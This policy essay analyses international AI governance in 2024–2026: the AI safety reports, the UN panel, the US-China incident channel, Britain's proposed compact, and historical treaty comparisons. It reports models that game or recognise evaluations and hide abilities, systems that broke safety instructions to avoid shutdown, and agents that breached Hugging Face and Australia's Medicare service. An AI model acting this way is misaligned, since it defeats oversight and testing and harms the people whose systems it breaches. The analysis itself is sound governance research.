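The second edition drops the first's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on dangers from the most capable models, partly because the UN panel would cover the wider subject. Meanwhile, the summits had broadened their focus towards skills, energy and access.

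### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* lists loss of control among the possible malfunctions of AI. It defines this as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. According to the report, experts broadly agreed that the systems of the time were not capable of this, but disagreed about the following several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but considered it grave enough to need attention.

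By 2026 the tests that might settle the argument had become less reliable than they were in 2025. Bengio and colleagues reported that models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

Ozone scientists also disagreed in 1986, but mostly about how much ozone the world would lose and when. AI experts disagree about whether the worst outcome is likely, which makes it easier for a reluctant government to wait. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed.

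Neither edition of the International AI Safety Report visibly affected the declaration that followed it, at Paris or New Delhi. There is some evidence that it had influence in China. Participants in a closed discussion in July 2026, summarised by Brookings, noted that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law.

### The UN panel and the vote on its members

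World leaders agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI within the United Nations. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out its rules. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them.

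The members review existing research and publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, along with shorter briefs. They are not allowed to cover military uses of AI. The UN General Assembly adopted these terms on 26 August 2025 without a vote.

Six months later the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list, which Secretary-General António Guterres had drawn from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2 (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026), with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to the Russian member's links with Russian state institutions.

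America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with China and Russia. Lauren Lovelace, the American delegate, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence" (Newsday, 2026). She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel still includes two American professors, along with two Chinese experts.

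China's delegate asked the panel to make help for developing countries a core issue. Chinese institutions had already endorsed a central role for the UN. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) proposed a UN-centred system of AI governance in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, written for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference. The two leading AI powers therefore disagree about whether the UN should assess AI at all, even before they discuss what the science shows.

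### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its findings in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. They declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the evidence.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concluded that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which pursue goals with little supervision, will follow instructions. In laboratory experiments, some systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel was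 less sure about biological weapons, judging that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make them but that the size of the danger remains poorly understood.

The report represents a "broad consensus", and its disclaimer adds that members need not endorse every point. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that this hides the disagreements the panel exists to record. They wanted the report to set competing views side by side and state how strong the evidence is for each. Dignum wanted the panel to succeed, having served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

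The two assessments broadly agree, but they are not independent, so a government that distrusts one has little reason to be persuaded by the other. Bengio leads both, and two senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel. The panel also cites the earlier report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma.

### The Geneva dialogue

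The 2025 resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies and campaigners discuss the panel's report. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

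The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, and no negotiated text. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise if people weigh its risks and countries build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, skills and institutions call for investment and cooperation.
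- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four deals with limits on the most capable models, and the consultations before the meeting help explain why. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

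According to the Global Network Initiative (2026), participants at a human rights event during the Geneva meetings complained that such forums let people speak without showing how their contributions affect the outcome. The second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly firmer task, because its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. This still falls well short of the 1985 Vienna resolution that opened talks on an ozone protocol. The General Assembly has not authorised any dialogue after the one in New York.

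### The lack of a unit

Negotiators could limit CFCs in 1987 because every government could count them in the same unit, kilograms. Kyoto's negotiators counted tonnes of greenhouse gas. The danger of an AI model has no such unit. Training compute is easy to count, but experts disagree widely about how much is dangerous, as the range of proposed thresholds shows.

The UN panel's findings suggest that test scores would be a poor alternative for setting a limit. Some models have memorised published answers, and many tests no longer distinguish capable models from better ones. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions chosen to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Governments would have had to revise a limit tied to either score before most of them could ratify it.

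A model that recognises a test may hide an ability, whether or not a person has told it to. A developer close to a limit could then appear to be safely below it. This problem does not arise with CFCs, because their weight does not depend on who measures it.

A panel can give negotiators a number without recommending a policy, as the IPCC did in 1990 when it estimated how much emissions would have to fall to keep atmospheric carbon dioxide steady. The AI panels can't yet offer such an estimate, because nobody knows how much danger corresponds to a given amount of any measurable input.

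### Evidence held by companies

The scientists who found the ozone hole took their own measurements from a station in Antarctica, but much of the evidence on frontier AI is inside the companies that build the models. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to figures the United Nations panel cites, and they design most of the safety tests for their own models. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel compared this arrangement with medicine and aviation, where outsiders check products to a common standard, and concluded that assurance about AI depends largely on "developer goodwill".

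Outsiders need different kinds of access to study different things about a model. For many ordinary tests, they only need to question a released model and record its answers. To look for hidden behaviour, some researchers train a small program on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. They can't do this with a closed model unless the company gives them access to its internals. To learn how people misuse a model, outsiders need usage records, which companies hold and have no common standard for sharing. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and study its internals, but even the developer can't see how people use these copies.

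Governments have unequal access to computing power and to evidence about AI. In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. The American government has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a June 2026 order allows companies to give it up to 30 days' access before a release. The government therefore probably sees more of the evidence than either panel does. Chinese delegates would have no way to check an American company's test results, and American officials would have the same difficulty with a Chinese company's.

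Company employees could bring some of this knowledge to the panel. The ozone treaty's technology panel drew on industry staff for the same reason. Oweke (2026) noted in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Governments had wanted to protect the panel from those firms' influence. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the panel had published no declarations of its members' interests. It had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave.

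They also complained that the panel criticises developers for assessing themselves but then relies on the developers' figures. This is fair, but the panel could not have written much about the newest models without those figures. It could still have marked which findings rest on them. Participants in the discussion that Brookings summarised suggested separating what companies should publish from what they should show only to official evaluators. That might ease companies' fears for their secrets, but both Washington and Beijing would have to trust the evaluators.

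### Whether governments should approve the text

The three assessments give governments very different roles.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in choosing experts | Nominate authors | Nominate advisers, not writers | Appoint all 40 members |
| Who settles the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair and writers | The members |
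| Time between reports | Six to seven years | About a year | A year |
| United States in 2026 | Said it would leave | Did not back the second edition | Voted against the members |
| China in 2026 | Member | Nominated an adviser | Voted for the members |

When governments designed the UN panel, they disagreed over whether they should have any influence on it. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments settled on a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own procedures.

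The argument for having governments approve a scientific report is that approval commits officials to its findings, as the IPCC's procedure does. The governments that nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report made no such commitment, and many of them signed declarations at Paris or New Delhi that passed over the report's main subject.

Approval also takes time, which is a bigger problem for AI than for climate because AI changes faster. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, which means it grows about three to eight times in a year. Even at the slower rate, it would grow more than a thousandfold over a six-year IPCC cycle. The trend may not last that long, but after even a few years of it, an IPCC-style report would describe models that nobody still used.

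Line-by-line approval also tends to weaken the text, since any participating government can hold out for milder wording. Tucker and colleagues consider this the IPCC's most serious independence problem. For AI, the governments with the most reason to soften a sentence would be those whose companies it concerned.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group, proposed that a separate advisory council review the UN panel's annual report, so that the panel could have political legitimacy without its scientists losing their independence. The 1986 ozone assessment is another model. Agencies from both sides of the dispute sponsored it, and the scientists finished it in about two years.

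The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms during the session that opens in September 2027, and could add a government review. That might not bring the United States back. In the 1980s American officials wanted an intergovernmental climate panel because it gave them some control over the discussion. In 2026 American officials objected to the UN having any authority over AI, and letting governments vote on the wording of a UN report would not meet that objection.

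## Incidents, rival blocs and the US-China talks, to December 2026

The Trump administration was preparing to discuss AI's dangers directly with China while it objected to any UN authority over the technology. In September 2026 the two governments promised regular talks and a channel for warnings about AI incidents, but neither promise limits what companies or armies may build.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

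President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, that their officials would meet to discuss AI. The officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for another round.

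Biden and Xi did agree on one narrow point in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The declaration included no means of checking compliance, and it was probably easy to agree to, since neither government is likely to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles.

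### How the talks resumed

Under President Trump the two governments held no official talks on AI until September 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Trump and Xi had raised the subject in Beijing in May. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that they agreed there to start a new round of safety talks, but Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that they discussed an official dialogue without formalising it.

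Each side had reasons to suspect the other's motives. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation (training one model on the output of another). The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and China called the accusation "groundless".

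The talks went ahead anyway on 20 September, when Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for economic policy, in New York. Quartz (2026) had reported in July that Bessent would lead the American side. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

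Each government sent mainly security and foreign policy officials to Geneva. The new arrangement assigns AI to the officials who negotiate tariffs. Unlike the Geneva delegations, they meet regularly and have direct access to their leaders. But a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks too.

### The Washington summit

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of their main meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI, "exactly where it is". He said China agreed, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump was rejecting guardrails in public while his Treasury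 secretary was proposing a formal channel in private.

The governments published the results on 26 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two sides agreed to set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November, and establish a channel for AI incidents. Separately, their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

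The White House announced the same dialogue and channel in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Stan (2026) quotes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese ministry wrote "AI" throughout. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, immediately wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

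The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The report quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make stable relations between the countries depend less on the two presidents. For AI this was a real change, because the Geneva talks had left nothing in place for the next administration to use.

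### What would trigger an alert

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that he expected the dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the governments also planned to exchange good practice in testing. The Chinese ministry's list had not included any of these topics.

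For a warning to be useful, several people must act in turn. Company staff must notice that a model has done something serious and tell their own government. Officials there must decide that the event is serious enough to report, then reach the right person in the other capital, who must believe the message and know what to do with it. So far the governments have promised only the line between the two capitals. They have not said who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

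The threshold is hard to set. If it is low, officials will send many messages that each reveal something about their country's models, but if it is high, they may stay silent in ambiguous cases, where a warning would help most. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether anyone in Washington had ordered it.

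Earlier hotlines between the two countries have not always worked. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States called the bombing an accident. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency.

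Researchers who spoke to Lim and Kok differed over how much the channel would achieve. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought it could become the two countries' first mechanism designed for AI crises, and saw it as an advantage that the channel does not require them to trust each other first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agreed that it would be easy to set up but doubted that officials would use it well, and expected it to do little to slow the competition. Both views fit the earlier two-state example. A warning system can prevent a misunderstanding between A and B, but it does not reduce the gain from pressing on.

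It is unclear whether officials held the November round of the dialogue. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, and either government could count that as the promised exchange, but the two presidents are unlikely to have worked through methods of testing models. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) advertised a public discussion of the dialogue and the channel for 23 November. Neither government appears to have announced a result by 5 December.

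### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum. Three days earlier, the American Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregated news report, says the presidents agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but without going into a definition. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

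*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, has one sentence about AI, in which Xi calls on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The sentence attributes this call to Xi alone and does not mention guardrails or military decisions. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account adds that Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, but describes no safety mechanism agreed by the leaders.

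The table sets the two governments' accounts of the three meetings side by side.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over any use of nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "super intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | An "AI" dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Minimum guardrails; humans involved in military decisions | Xi calls for coordination on safety risks and for human control of AI |

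Chinese summaries of such meetings are usually brief, so the missing sentence does not prove that Xi agreed to nothing. But the Chinese government published the promise about nuclear weapons in 2024, and it has not done the same for the Shenzhen understanding. The only evidence that China accepted the understanding is Bessent's word.

Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and, in the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first rule but probably not the second. Neither rule defines involvement, which could mean an officer studying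 each target before a strike or approving a list of a thousand at once.

Bessent insisted the understanding had nothing to do with competition. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Roytburg reported during the September visit that Xi's government had wanted looser chip controls, but it got tighter ones.

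On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches. Trump's positions are consistent, however, if the administration objects to international institutions but not to promises between two governments.

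Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met as a group in Shenzhen on the same day and issued a "Declaration toward Peace". According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable. The declaration would have been a natural place to extend the Lima promise about AI and nuclear weapons to Russia. The summary of what the three agreed on in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) covers UN reform, fuel, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI.

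### China's organisation and the American answer

China has meanwhile been gathering other countries around its own project, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it founded in July 2026. Roytburg counts 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Times counts 28 partners, mostly from the Global South, but probably leaves out China itself. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

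China presents the organisation to developing countries mainly as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating it. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as a reference to American chip controls. Under the ozone agreements, poorer countries received money and technology in return for accepting limits. As Roytburg describes it, China's organisation offers them access to AI without requiring similar commitments.

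Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, gave the Chinese position some unexpected support at the same Security Council meeting. His team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue thought the greater danger was that a few companies and countries control the technology.

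The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also addressed the council, on 23 September, and asked governments to write shared rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that governments start with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's promises, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. The United States and China have taken up only the alert system, and only between themselves.

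The companies stood to benefit from the kind of rules they proposed. Requirements for extensive testing and verification are easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet, as Roytburg notes, and both Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models.

Trump responded for the American government the same week, telling the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. According to Stan, the administration had also asked the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, not to govern AI. The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026, which gives it considerable influence over the agenda. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Washington had hollowed out the agenda and regarded the leaders' summit largely as a setting for Trump to meet Xi.

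### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, and nations would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

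This returns to the subject of Bletchley, which the later summits gradually dropped. The G20 includes the United States and China, so a British text would need both to agree. Xi has already called for human control in almost the same words. The American position is harder to change, because the United States has asked the G20 to leave AI alone, and independent checks are close to the oversight it opposes. Disclosure of incidents may have better prospects, because the United States has proposed a version of it to China. If G20 governments defined an incident, they would also fill the largest gap in the US-China channel.

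### The year's alarms and what governments did

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that it had no evidence that anyone's individual records were accessed. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning tighter rules.

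Australia is a close American ally and belongs to the international network of AI testing institutes, but neither connection brought it an early warning. The delay arose before any government was involved, and a hotline between governments cannot pass on information that a company has not disclosed. Harjani criticized the US-China proposal for leaving out the private sector. The American government can ask companies for information, and a June 2026 order lets companies offer it early access to models, but the plans announced for the channel do not require companies to report anything.

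The Hugging Face hack followed in July. Lim and Kok write that it made calls for independent safety evaluations and common global standards more urgent. Bessent proposed the alert system to China two months later. The hack may have influenced the proposal, but Lim and Kok report no remark by Bessent linking the two.

In September the warnings came from inside the industry. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown so that safety work could catch up. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger", which gave American officials a reason not to slow down. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic the same month and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's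 safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Trump said "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" twelve days after Amodei's essay and one day after the Security Council meeting. The remark implied that existing law enforcement was enough, but his administration agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel that week. Xi spoke of human control and agreed to the same two arrangements. Britain's main response was the compact that Burnham proposed two months later. None of the three governments responded to the warnings by proposing a binding international limit on frontier AI.

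The latest alarm came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the public faced no immediate threat. They had told the American government first. On 2 December the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

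Governments moved much faster here than in the Medicare case. The companies had reported the finding to Washington before announcing it, officials knew what to do about a weak algorithm, and a replacement standard already existed. The United States and China have yet to define an incident for their channel, and they would have to decide whether a finding like this one belongs there. No model had escaped anyone's control and nobody had reported an attack, but the weakness affects systems in every country that uses the algorithms. A government that warned a rival would help the rival protect its networks, but might also give up an advantage in espionage.

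### Preparations for the Miami summit

The G20 leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami that belongs to the president's family. Their senior officials plan a final preparatory meeting from 10 to 12 December to settle remaining disagreements, according to The Miami Focal's *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026). *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that local experts expect AI to be a major topic.

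Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of the year there. AsiaOne reports that they still have to complete a round of tariff cuts and decide the future of their trade truce, and Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view". They could also set a date for the next round of the AI dialogue or say what their incident channel is for. In September, analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) noted that the two countries share the risks of AI while competing to lead in it, and November's chip controls have sharpened that competition.

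## Which came first: science, crisis, great-power deal or lower cost

If Trump and Xi reach an understanding on AI in Miami, it may not be enough to produce binding limits. In three earlier cases, great powers made a deal before the general agreement, but only one of the three, the ban on biological weapons, led to such limits.

### Nine attempts at agreement

The table shows which conditions were in place before governments settled each result. A "yes" under low cost means the governments whose consent the agreement needed had good reason to think they could meet the proposed limit cheaply. A question mark means a reasonable historian could give the opposite answer.

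| Attempt | Shared assessment | Focal crisis | Great-power deal | Low cost | Binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Yes | No? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vienna, 1985 | Yes? | No | No | No? | No |
| Montreal, 1987 | Yes | No? | No? | Yes? | Yes |
| London, 1990 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Climate convention, 1992 | Yes | No? | No | No | No |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Yes | No | No? | Yes? | Yes |
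| Inspection text, 2001 | Yes? | No? | No | No | No |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Paris, 2015 | Yes | No | Yes | No? | No |

Twelve of the 36 answers have a question mark, and four of those concern crises. The nerve gas accidents at Dugway and Okinawa alarmed the public, but the treaty that followed banned biological weapons, not chemical ones. According to Benedick, most scientists treated the ozone hole as an anomaly while delegates negotiated the Montreal Protocol. The hot American summer of 1988 came before the climate convention but had little visible effect on its terms. The anthrax letters of 2001 arrived after the United States had rejected the inspection text but before the conference at which the talks collapsed.

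Science and crisis more clearly came before the 1990 London agreement, because by then the ozone hole was famous and the case against CFCs was strong. How strong it was is still debated. Benedick wrote that the Ozone Trends Panel of 1988 implicated CFCs beyond dispute. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, reads the panel's report as showing a consensus that ozone was falling worldwide, but not on why.

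The doubt about Vienna's assessment arises because, around 1980, the European Community, the British government, two American institutions and two UN agencies each had their own report. The NASA scientist Robert Watson told Grundmann that industry dwelt on the differences between them (*Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, 2002). Watson pushed for a single international report, which appeared only after Vienna. In the talks on biological weapons inspections, the VEREX experts did work together, but they studied possible remedies rather than the danger.

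Whether Montreal and Kyoto rested on great-power deals depends on whether the term covers deals made within UN talks or after a treaty conference. For Montreal, Tolba brokered the compromise between the American and European positions inside the UN talks. For Kyoto, the European Union struck its trade bargain with Russia seven years after the conference but before the protocol could take effect.

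The remaining doubts are about whether lower costs came first. At Vienna, the Europeans called an aerosol ban a burden, although the American ban had cost little. Substitutes for CFCs were promising in 1987 but not ready. The Kyoto Protocol was cheap for Russia, whose ratification it came to need to take effect, and expensive for the United States, which withdrew. By 2015, shale gas had made emissions cuts easier for the United States, and anti-smog policies had made them easier for China, but neither country would accept a binding target.

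### Matches and misses

A case matches an explanation if the condition was present and limits followed, or if the condition was absent and no limits followed. Guessing "no limits" every time would be right in five of the nine cases, so an explanation must match at least six to do better than that guess.

| Condition | Matches, as marked above | If the ozone hole was a crisis for the Montreal negotiators | If all twelve doubtful answers change |
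|---|---|---|---|
| Shared assessment | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Focal crisis | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Great-power deal | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Low cost | 9 | 9 | 5 |

Low cost matches every case in the first count, but its lead depends on four doubtful answers. If all four are wrong, it does no better than the guess. Crisis gains a point if the ozone hole counts for Montreal, and would score eight if Dugway and Okinawa also counted and the anthrax letters and the summer of 1988 did not.

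It is also unclear whether Kyoto succeeded, because the protocol never bound the United States or China. If it counts as a failure, crisis also gets nine matches out of nine on the most favourable reading. The shared assessment and the great-power deal each get at most six, whichever answers are chosen.

In the first count, every miss for the shared assessment is a case where scientists had reported and governments still set no limits. These misses suggest that an assessment is not enough to bring agreement, but agreement may still require one, since every successful attempt had an assessment. It is doubtful whether Vienna and the 2001 text had one, but both failed, so they are consistent with that requirement either way. If all nine attempts had an assessment, though, the comparison cannot show what would have happened without one.

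The timing of changes in position suggests that lower cost mattered more than crisis. Britain kept opposing controls on ozone-depleting chemicals after the ozone hole was discovered, and the United States kept its nerve gas after the nerve gas accidents. The cost of agreeing, however, had fallen before the agreements were made. American officials had decided that biological weapons had little military value before the ban, American producers had accepted controls before the Montreal talks opened, and Russia's emissions had fallen far below its limit before it ratified Kyoto. Still, the prospect of a treaty was itself one reason companies spent money on substitutes.

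### Communities of experts

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) makes the most developed case for science in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*. He argues that officials facing an unfamiliar problem, such as a threat to the ozone layer, may not know where their country's interests lie, so they turn to specialists. Haas calls a network of these specialists an epistemic community if its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. The network gains influence as its members take posts in governments and international secretariats. Governments they persuade may then put pressure on others.

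Haas applied this to ozone in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), drawing on more than 35 interviews from 1988 to 1990. He concluded that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials had affected the timing and strictness of the controls. They did so chiefly by influencing the United States and DuPont, and this changed the situation for other governments and firms.

This claim differs from the one in the table. An assessment panel reports and leaves the decision to governments, while the members of Haas's network want a particular policy and work inside governments to get it. The climate panel's failure to bring binding limits therefore does not refute Haas. He also qualified his theory, writing that such networks' influence remains "strongly conditioned by the distribution of power internationally". He took this partly from a study of economic planning after the Second World War, in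 which experts' agreement mattered only on subjects politicians were not fighting over.

The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes the Council of Economic Advisers' influence on the cabinet as previously underreported, and reports that Reagan gave handwritten guidance on the ozone negotiations. The economists needed atmospheric scientists' predictions to value the skin cancer deaths that controls would prevent, so both groups can claim some of the credit.

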